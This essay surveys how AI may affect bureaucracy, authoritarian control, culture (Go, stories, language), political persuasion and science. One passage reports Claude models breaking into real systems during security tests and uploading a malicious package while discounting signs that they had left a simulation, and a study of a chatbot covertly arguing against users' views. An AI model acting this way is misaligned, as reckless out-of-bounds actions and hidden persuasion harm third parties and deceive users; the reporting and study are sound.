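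Unusual cases are a bigger problem. Developers train statistical models to perform well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations. An official who meets a case the rules don't cover may realise that the policy needs changing, whereas an algorithm may apply its old categories with high confidence. If a ministry used AI to summarise 10,000 public comments on a new rule, the summary would probably list the main complaints accurately, but it could easily omit the one comment describing a defect nobody else had noticed, which might be the most useful.

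### Why AI may both strengthen and blind a dictatorship

Authoritarian governments have an obvious use for surveillance systems. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese records of government contracts with records of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

Censorship has also become faster. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat whose joke to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality never arrived. But Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, reports that human censors still judge ambiguous cases, because people keep inventing puns and code words that the software doesn't yet recognize.

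Frightened people hide their opinions, so the more a state represses them, the less its AI can learn about what dissent looks like. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes an early summary of Yang's results from an experiment and Chinese censorship data. The AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people say what they really think. Data from freer countries helped, but according to Law, simulations suggest that such data don't make up for the bias.

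Searching for rare threats also produces many false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it classifies 99% of people correctly, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either act on the alerts, which wastes time and angers the public, or ignore them.

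Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and the police could check them all. Better AI would help less with the other two obstacles they describe. Citizens change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials falsify data to please their superiors.

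The two sides cite evidence about different tasks. AI makes it much easier to find a known person in a crowd or block a known phrase. It is worse at inferring what a frightened population privately thinks or predicting which unknown citizen will protest next. A government could therefore become better at suppressing small protests but be caught unprepared by a large one.

A state that relies on AI could also deceive itself. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the size of the harvest, the central government took grain based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Officials today might ask a language model to assess their province instead. Chinese developers already train models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Farrell and Shalizi suggest that a state that relied on such models could lose sight of facts that conflict with its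 ideology. Junior officials would also have an incentive to plant flattering documents where the model would find them.

Even with accurate surveillance, a regime relies on people to make arrests. A summary of Jie Lian's later article on the Journal of Democracy's author page points out that these enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Truex, in *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, quotes the opposite fear, that AI would free rulers from this dependence on other people.

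### Is it a mistake to call these models agents?

Shalizi is blunter than the joint article in denying that language models are agents. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* says that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, don't reason or plan, and lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. On this view, a model's answer is a sample of the text that would probably follow the prompt. If a user tells it to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks fearing an uncontrollable language model makes as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue running wild.

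Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as emerging self-motivated agents. A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, like asking how much Tuesday weighs, and no experiment could settle a question that rests on one. But the 2025 article treats agency partly as a factual question. It says that agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates, and design new goals. It grants that an artificial system could in principle do all this, but says existing ones are very far from it.

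In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system, which ran an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Nobody had written this proof before, so the system did more than locate existing work, which is all a card catalogue can do.

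Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempts to hide these actions, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

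Proving a theorem doesn't by itself require a mind, as a story from Shalizi's post illustrates. In January 1956, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wanted to try out their theorem-proving program, but their computer hadn't arrived, so they wrote the program's rules on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one small step when called on, and together they proved theorems that none of them was trying to prove. The group wasn't a new person with ambitions of its own, but it would be odd to deny that reasoning had taken place in the room. The same goes for a three-day search that ends in a correct proof.

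The break-ins were actions in a changing world, which is one of the items on the article's list. The evidence on revising beliefs is mixed. A long search for a proof has to abandon approaches that fail, but the models in the security tests gave too little weight to signs that they had left the simulation. Neither case involved important new goals, because people chose the conjecture and the testers set the tasks. The evidence therefore counts heavily against Shalizi's claim that these systems don't reason or plan, but much less against the claim that they aren't self-motivated.

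Farrell and Shalizi could reply that the agent, if there is one, is the whole arrangement of model, software and human instructions, and that the model alone only predicts text. They also cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. But hospitals and governments will use whole arrangements, and one such arrangement kept to its task for three days. A system can also do damage without choosing its own goals, since the malicious package was just as real whoever set the task.

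### Can something be both?

Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic response to Farrell and Shalizi, explains belief in autonomous AI with an idea from the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács. Lukács argued that in a market society, relations between people come to look like things with a life of their own. A chatbot fits this description well, because its users seem to be dealing with a machine when they are really dealing with the work of millions of people.

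That may explain why the belief is attractive, but it doesn't show that it's false. A company also consists of relations between people, and it still bids for contracts and fights lawsuits. Shalizi himself wrote, in a passage that Farrell's newsletter quotes, that markets and bureaucracies have an implacable "drive" to expand. He chose the word because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. If a bureaucracy can push in one direction for decades without a mind, lacking a mind doesn't make a language model passive.

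*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls language models a new kind of social actor, in the sociological sense of anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others in a social system. The models' answers guide individual decisions, which add up to collective outcomes and change the conditions for later decisions. This definition of a social actor applies whether or not the models have minds, but it is so broad that it might also include a stock-market index.

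"Social technology" describes where a system's material comes from and which people it connects, while "agent" describes what it does in pursuit of an objective. Both descriptions are needed, because someone who used only one would miss some problems. Suppose the job applicant lets an AI agent send out fifty applications overnight, and each employer uses another AI system to rank them. The ranking system is a coarse-graining, so it matters which candidates lose out because of what it ignores. The applicant's agent is pursuing a goal, so it matters whether it will invent a qualification to get her an interview.

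### What would count against the account?

Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict the future or to test their approach against its rivals. They say such a test would be unfair because a complex description is bound to be more accurate than a simple one. Their refusal makes the account hard to refute, which is a weakness in a guide to the long term. But some of their claims have consequences that people could check.

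They say that no plausible AGI descended from current technology can replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. They would be wrong if a country ran its benefits system for ten years with hardly any officials, and claimants won no more appeals than before and found it no harder to get unfair rules changed. They also make a "hesitant bet" that AI will leave bureaucracies harder to control than critics fear and enthusiasts hope. That bet would fail if leaders' orders reached the public unaltered and leaders heard about failures promptly.

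The claim about self-motivation would be wrong if systems built on language models repeatedly took up important goals nobody had given them and kept pursuing them across tasks. A few odd remarks in a transcript wouldn't refute it, because a model can produce text about having goals without acting on them.

Their most general claim is that AI will always do worse in unusual situations than in common ones. The recent proofs show that AI can solve novel problems, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. A welfare office has no such check, so a fairer test would compare AI with experienced caseworkers on the most unusual one per cent of claims. If models keep favouring what is common in their training data, this could affect not only government but also the stories, songs and ideas that people produce with AI's help.

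## How could AI change the way culture is made and passed on?

A model's bias towards common material changes a culture only if people adopt what the model produces and pass it on. Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect their behaviour. They explain changes in culture by three processes. Variation means that different versions of something exist, such as several ways to open a game. Transmission means that one person acquires a version from another, through teaching or imitation. Selection means that some versions become more common because people are more likely to adopt them.

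The board game Go shows how variation, transmission and selection work in culture. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Over centuries, players have developed sequences of corner moves, called joseki, that leave both sides with roughly equal chances. A new joseki begins when a player tries an unusual move (variation). Other players learn it from a teacher or a game record (transmission) and keep using it if it works (selection).

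In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that AI affects the variation, transmission and selection of culture all at once. They link major changes in European culture between 1300 and 1600 to one process each: gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived taste for classical ideals changed selection. Today a Go program can find a new move, a chatbot can explain it to a beginner, and a recommendation system can show the beginner more games that feature it.

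### What happened to Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The program estimated that a human would have played its 37th move in the second game one time in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner patterns people already used and then found variations on them, which are now standard in top-level play.

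*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers measured the quality of each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Quality hardly improved for 66 years and then rose sharply. After AlphaGo's victory, players also departed earlier in the game from sequences that had been played before.

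The players had evidently learned something more general than a memorised list of the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues set aside the 40% of moves that matched the program's choice, they found that the other 60% had still improved. Players' replies to opponents who had just left the program's preferred line also improved.

Go players can all become more original than their predecessors while becoming more like one another. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues studied the first eight moves in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular pattern of recent years was almost unknown before February 2017, when the first superhuman Go program became publicly available, but it soon made up 18.7% of play. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been 8% to 13% for about fifteen years, then jumped to 37%.

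Variety is easier to picture as an "effective number" of patterns. If sᵢ is the share of pattern i, then

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²

The effective number of patterns is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of play. Four equally common patterns have an effective number of 4, but if one accounts for 97% of play and the others for 1% each, the effective number is only 1.06. In the data of Choi and colleagues, the sum of squared shares, a standard index of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. Professionals therefore went from the equivalent of about 200 equally common corner patterns to about 20.

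AI looks less important in the longer history of Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) mapped openings up to 50 moves deep from 1600 to 2024 and found that play became concentrated in fewer regions of the map during the internet era. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that variety in Beheim's data peaked in the early 1980s and that superhuman programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. The decline in variety accompanied a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones, and that shift began before AlphaGo.

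These findings are compatible, because two professionals can play the same eight moves in a corner and still reach very different whole-board positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds that professionals now sustain positions in which distant parts of the board depend more on one another. It also cites research in which openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. AI very probably made corner play more uniform, but the evidence that it made Go as a whole more uniform is weak.

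### Better stories that resemble one another

Youngblood and colleagues review two experiments, one on writing and one on invention, that show the same split between AI's effects on individuals and on groups. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who had AI help wrote short stories that were individually more creative but more similar to one another. In a 2025 study, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people working without AI was unique, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

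Nobody in such a group would notice the loss of variety from their own work. In a further experiment, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. A castle with a breeze might be a good idea for one toy company, but it becomes a problem when nine companies have the same idea without knowing about each other.

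These studies collected work from people who never saw one another's results. In a real toy market, the second person to invent a toy castle would find one already on sale and might try something else. The experiments show how AI affects a set of first drafts, but they do not establish how it affects a culture.

Results from the book market differ from those of the story experiment. Youngblood and colleagues cite research in which AI-assisted books rose from almost none in 2022 to more than half of new releases in 2025. New releases on Amazon roughly tripled, and their average quality fell. But readers had more moderately good books to choose from, and the estimated value they got beyond what they paid rose by about 7%. That figure doesn't measure variety, and other research finds that plot elements recur far more often across AI-written stories than across human ones.

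### When everyone copies the same summary

A simple model shows how fast variety could fall once people do pass things on. Suppose 1,000 Go players start with 100 equally common corner patterns. In every round, each player consults an AI system with probability p. The system gives everyone the same summary of the best play, which is to use pattern A. Players who consult it switch to A, and the others keep what they have. After t rounds, the average share of players still using something else is

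0.99 × (1 − p)^t

The table uses p = 10%. In the last column, another 5% of players also invent a pattern of their own in each round.

| Rounds | Share using A, nothing new | Effective number, nothing new | Effective number, 5% invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 11% | 50 | 53 |
| 5 | 42% | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Long run | 100% | 1 | 2.2 |

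If nothing new enters, everyone eventually plays A, and a lower p only delays this. If players invent with probability m, the share of A levels off at p ÷ (p + m), and the effective number settles near (1 + m/p)². That is about 4 if players invent as often as they copy, and about 16 if they invent three times as often. The long-run result depends on the ratio of invention to copying, so even a rarely used AI system could greatly reduce variety in a field where hardly anyone tries anything new.

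Variety collapses in this model because the system gives everyone the same answer. If it recommended patterns in proportion to their popularity, each pattern's share would stay the same on average, and only chance would reduce variety. If players divided equally among five systems with different favourites, the effective number of patterns would settle at 5. The model also leaves out any reward for being different. Opponents prepare for the patterns they expect, so a pattern can become more valuable as it gets rarer. A song that sounds like nothing else on the radio may have a similar advantage.

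### Learning from a machine after it has gone

A machine's discovery can become part of human culture only if people keep teaching it to one another. In a 2022 experiment, people copied an unintuitive AI strategy that worked better than their own, but later learners didn't adopt it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with a different outcome. The researchers asked 1,155 people to choose paths through networks whose links gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, so this was hard to discover. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations,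 three members of the first generation were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. Players in each later generation, all of them human, saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

One of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the strategy unaided. In nine of the 15 mixed populations of people and machines, people used it in every generation after the machines left. In the other six, it spread for a while and then died out. Many players could explain the strategy in writing, so they weren't just imitating moves.

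Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. Go moves discovered by machines meet these conditions reasonably well. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes don't, because biologists can use them but haven't been able to develop new intuitions from them. People would lose that knowledge if they lost the machine. Much of culture fails the third condition, because things like songs and funeral customs have no clear measure of how well they work.

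Even in Go, learning from a machine differs from learning from a teacher. The programs estimate the chance of winning after each move but don't explain their estimates. Choi and colleagues think this lack of explanation is why the strongest professionals changed their play most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of corner play among the top tenth of players and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* adds that the programs are so strong that they make poor partners for reviewing a game, but that people use them anyway and lose some of the conversation that used to be part of a review.

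Chatbots may influence how people speak, even people who never use them. Someone who keeps reading "delve", a word that chatbots have tended to overuse, may begin to say it, and a colleague may pick it up from her. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats AI-written text as a new input to language change, which nobody plans and which results from countless separate conversations. This influence is hard to distinguish from ordinary language change. A rise in spoken uses of "delve" after 2022 would be weak evidence, because the word may already have been spreading and some speakers read from scripts that AI drafted. The evidence would be better if "delve" became more common in unscripted speech while close synonyms that chatbots don't favour did not, and if the rise began among groups that took up chatbots early.

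AI can transmit errors of judgement. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made slightly biased judgements, giving one of two answers 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgements gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the network started at 50% and drifted to 61%. The bias didn't grow when people learned only from other people. In this case AI made people's judgements more extreme, which is a different problem from making culture more uniform.

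### Who does the selecting?

Well before chatbots, recommendation systems were influencing which parts of a culture spread, because they determine which songs, posts and people a user encounters. They often favour what is already popular. *Machine Culture* cites research finding that the "who to follow" feature on Twitter, now X, mostly benefited users who already had the largest followings.

People contribute to this narrowing too. A study of 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a site where users alter one another's AI-generated images, found that users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, even though more novel ones led to more popular results. Users also select among AI systems, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out. If they prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, its developer has a reason to make it more agreeable.

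A chatbot can influence selection more directly by arguing for a belief. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The experiments on debaters and canvassers described earlier also found AI highly persuasive. In all of these studies, though, the researchers arranged the persuasion.

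*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations).

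This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly turn a population against a policy within a few months. It is weaker evidence about decades, because small effects might add up if they fade slowly enough. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments with open persuasion, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If covert effects fade at those rates and each month brings the same amount of new persuasion, the total levels off at about 1.1 to 1.3 points, however many years this continues. But the total could become much larger if part of the effect never fades, or if people grow up with the chatbot and have no earlier opinion to return to. No experiment has yet tested either possibility.

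The content of an argument may also affect whether people pass it on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. However, arguments for the conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote, while arguments against it greatly improved them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

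AI persuasion has had no dramatic visible effect outside experiments so far. Sponsors spent over $187 million on advertisements made with AI before the American midterm elections of November 2026, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Most of the advertisements supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. We can't tell from one election what would have happened without the advertisements, and many were too absurd to believe. More broadly, Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to highly persuasive systems, yet there is no evidence that these systems are persuading people on a large scale.

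### Could lost variety come back?

In the model of the Go players, variety survives if enough new patterns enter, and AI can supply them. It can add strategies that almost nobody would find alone, like the one that only one person in 600 discovered. Groups that mix people and AI may also keep more variety than groups of only people or only AI. In an experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, participants in a network selected and rewrote one another's stories. The stories in AI-only networks were the most varied at first but grew more alike, and those in mixed networks eventually became more varied. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots, so each made up for a weakness of the other. Combining different AI models in one network also helped somewhat.

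Competition between models protects variety only if they give different answers. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so five rival chatbots might recommend the same corner pattern, and the effective number would fall to 1, as it does with a single system. Developers also increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Doing this repeatedly can cause "model collapse", in which a model's output narrows to a few common types. Fresh human material can help prevent this, which gives developers a commercial reason to want people to keep writing.

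Chess provides evidence for both sides. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the more AI feedback players on a chess platform had received, the less varied their openings were as a group. But the variety of openings has also grown greatly over the centuries. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White's first moves were about as varied as if players had chosen among 1.3 equally common options, according to the entropy figures in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top-level play was 3.7. After a million training steps, AlphaZero still spread its preferences over the equivalent of about seven first moves, so a very strong program doesn't have to reduce the game to one correct opening.

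The experiments on stories and toys lasted for one or a few sessions, and the record of Go since AlphaGo covers only ten years, so neither can show a loss of variety lasting a century. Such a loss would also be hard to forecast. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that culture becomes harder to predict as AI systems take part in it.

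Some losses would be much easier to reverse than others. A Go player can revive a corner pattern from 1985 by looking it up in a database. A small language is harder to revive once people stop speaking it. *Machine Culture* notes that language models represent such languages poorly because they have little text to learn from, so a community that relies on AI for its writing could gradually lose its own forms of expression. The paper also describes projects that use language models to revive endangered languages. These projects have the best chance while fluent speakers are still alive to correct the model's mistakes.

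## Does AI widen or narrow what people know?

Whether AI adds to knowledge depends on what we count. AI may change how many results researchers produce, how wide a range of questions they study, and how much anyone understands, and these need not move in the same direction. A proof, for example, can remain in a database after the last person who understood it has retired. And if a hundred biologists use AI to publish three times as many papers about half as many proteins, they produce more results but study a narrower range of questions. They understand more only if they can explain more about why proteins behave as they do.

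Results alone may be enough for economic growth, since a drug can work even if nobody knows why. The range of what people know and how well they understand it matter more over a century, because they affect which questions later researchers can ask.

### More papers on fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of results and range, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature published in 2026. They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and trained a language model to identify those that had used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The model's choices agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

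Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began to lead projects 1.37 years sooner. But teams that used AI had about two junior members on average, compared with about three on other teams.

To measure range, Hao and colleagues used software that places each paper at a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar topics close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that scientists use AI where data are plentiful.

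Scientists who take up AI may already be more ambitious or better equipped, so the study can't show how much of this is due to AI. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

The evidence that AI narrows science as a whole is weaker still. The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science with AI and science without it. Adding papers to a literature can't remove topics from it, so the range of topics shrinks only if scientists leave other questions to work on ones that suit AI. Nobody can observe what those scientists would otherwise have studied. People who share any tool probably cluster to some extent, since each tool helps with only some questions. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that rely on some other popular method. Most of the AI in the data is also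 older than chatbots, and the results for language models are preliminary.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that AI research tends to be more novel and more cited than other research, though much depends on how scientists use AI. Both findings can be true, because each paper may combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group resemble one another more, just as AI made individual stories more creative and more alike.

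### Producing more and understanding less

Citations and topics are weak measures of understanding. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI could leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* explains three forms of this mistake. In the illusion of depth, a scientist who can get an answer from an AI system mistakes the system's knowledge for her own. In the illusion of breadth, a field drifts towards questions that AI can test and overlooks the rest. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists forget that an AI system can have biases too.

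The illusion of breadth is easy to imagine in psychology, where some researchers hope to use chatbots in place of human subjects. A chatbot can answer a thousand questionnaires in an afternoon, but an experimenter can't deprive it of sleep or observe it forming friendships. If journals filled up with chatbot questionnaires, psychology would look busier than ever, and few people would notice that experiments on sleep and friendship were missing. Messeri and Crockett describe this illusion as a risk but don't measure how often scientists fall for it.

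In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) consider how science could slow down even if AI helps every scientist who uses it. The number of papers has grown exponentially but progress hasn't kept up, which they call the production-progress paradox. Universities rewarded quantity long before chatbots existed, and AI makes it easier to produce more papers. It also lets researchers use methods they don't fully understand. Kapoor and Narayanan had already found errors in more than 600 papers in AI-based science.

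Suppose a field's reviewers can carefully read 100 papers a month. Scientists submit 100, of which 10 are important, and the reviewers find all 10. AI then helps the same scientists submit 300, of which 12 are important. If the reviewers can't tell in advance which ones to read, they will find about 4, so the field learns less even though each scientist produces more. With a filter that reliably discarded 200 weak papers, the reviewers would find all 12. So far the pressure on reviewers seems to be growing. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science, reports that checking AI-generated papers takes so much human effort that it makes publishing slower and more expensive.

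Another possible explanation for the paradox is that ideas are getting harder to find, as Jones and Tonetti infer from past data. If so, progress might have slowed even more without the extra papers. There is also no agreed measure of scientific progress, so it will be hard to tell whether AI has sped it up or slowed it down.

### How good advice could empty a common store of knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how a community could lose its knowledge even though each member sensibly takes good advice. Doctors are one of its examples. To treat a patient well, a doctor has to be right about both general medicine, such as how a disease works, and the particular patient. When she studies a difficult case, she learns about the patient and also produces a little general knowledge, which reaches other doctors through conversations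 and case reports. That contribution is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

The scraps add up to a shared stock, which each cohort of doctors passes on to the next:

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (stock + new contributions) + drift

The stock measures how precise the community's general knowledge is (one divided by the variance of its best estimate). The formula includes drift because diseases and treatments change, so old knowledge goes out of date.

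A larger stock of general knowledge encourages people to make an effort to learn, because facts about a patient are of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. AI advice reduces that effort by giving the doctor facts about her patient, so that she gains less from studying the case herself. In the basic model, the advice adds nothing to the stock of general knowledge.

General knowledge collapses completely, whatever its starting level, if the advice is accurate enough and the elasticity of people's effort, ε, is above four. An elasticity above four means that people cut their effort by more than 4% when the benefit of a little more effort falls by 1%. The threshold is four because, when the stock of general knowledge, X, is close to zero, keeping it level takes effort proportional to X², but people supply effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above four, the effort people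 supply falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, so the stock falls to zero. If ε is below four, better advice still reduces the stock, but some of it survives.

Suppose the elasticity is 5. A doctor who didn't study a case at all would be right about the patient 68% of the time without AI and 92% of the time with it. A treatment succeeds only if she is right about both medicine and the patient.

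| Cohort | Right about general medicine | Right about the patient | Treatment succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 92% | 84% | 77% |
| 1st with AI | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| 2nd | 82% | 92% | 75% |
| 3rd | 75% | 92% | 68% |
| 10th | 50% | 92% | 46% |

The table shows solutions to the paper's equations for invented values (α = 1.2, ΔX = 1, σ² = 1, Σ² = 0.25, λI = 6.8, λG × I = 68 and τA = 2), so the order of events matters but the speed of the fall does not. The first doctors with AI do better than anyone before them, but they study so little that the second cohort inherits less knowledge. No doctor has any reason to give up the AI, because without it she would do even worse.

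Less accurate advice can leave people better off. If AI alone were right about the patient 84% of the time, treatments would succeed 74% of the time in the long run, slightly below the original 77%, but doctors would work much less. If a successful treatment is worth 1, the burden of their effort would fall from 0.08 to 0.01, and the net benefit would rise from 0.69 to 0.72. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best level of accuracy is between none and perfect.

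The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, draws a drastic policy from this. Governments would suspend the use of AI agents until the stock of collective knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice. Better sharing of what people learn would also help, without making AI worse. But in the model, the highest AI accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its capacity to share, so sharing would have to improve enormously to keep up with steadily better AI.

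Some evidence supports the first step of the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to chatbots. People also read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings show that people contribute less to particular websites, but not that programmers know less or that effort is anywhere near elastic enough for collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often leaving out this elasticity condition. Medicine may be fairly safe because, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, compulsory years of training make effort less elastic.

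Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the assumptions that everyone in a cohort is identical and that cohorts don't overlap. Real communities contain old people who keep teaching and young people who enjoy learning for its own sake. Even a few of them would make a large difference. In the example, if enthusiasts kept contributing a twentieth as much as doctors did before AI, regardless of the reward, the stock of knowledge would never run out, and doctors would be right about general medicine about 73% of the time in the long run.

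The other questionable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension of their model where AI generates new knowledge without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but better AI advice still does harm as long as AI-generated knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human knowledge. How well it can substitute became a practical question for mathematicians in 2026.

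### Proofs that few people understand

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a controlled test called First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online, and experts graded the answers of four AI systems. At least one system produced an essentially publishable solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

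Then, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that the proof ran to 166 pages but contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide. By October, OpenAI had released more than 350 findings across many fields, according to Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*.

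Three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that wants to show off its model has no reason to spend years on that work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the paper, compares the result to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air.

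Tao's essay divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and getting it into textbooks. AI has greatly sped up finding and verifying. One online collection of problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has yet been willing to vouch for many of them. Tao expects AI to get better at explaining, but he warns that a perfectly smooth proof may be hard to learn from, even if it is easy to read. When a human author apologises for a clumsy step or proves a small point with unusual care, the reader learns where the difficulty lies.

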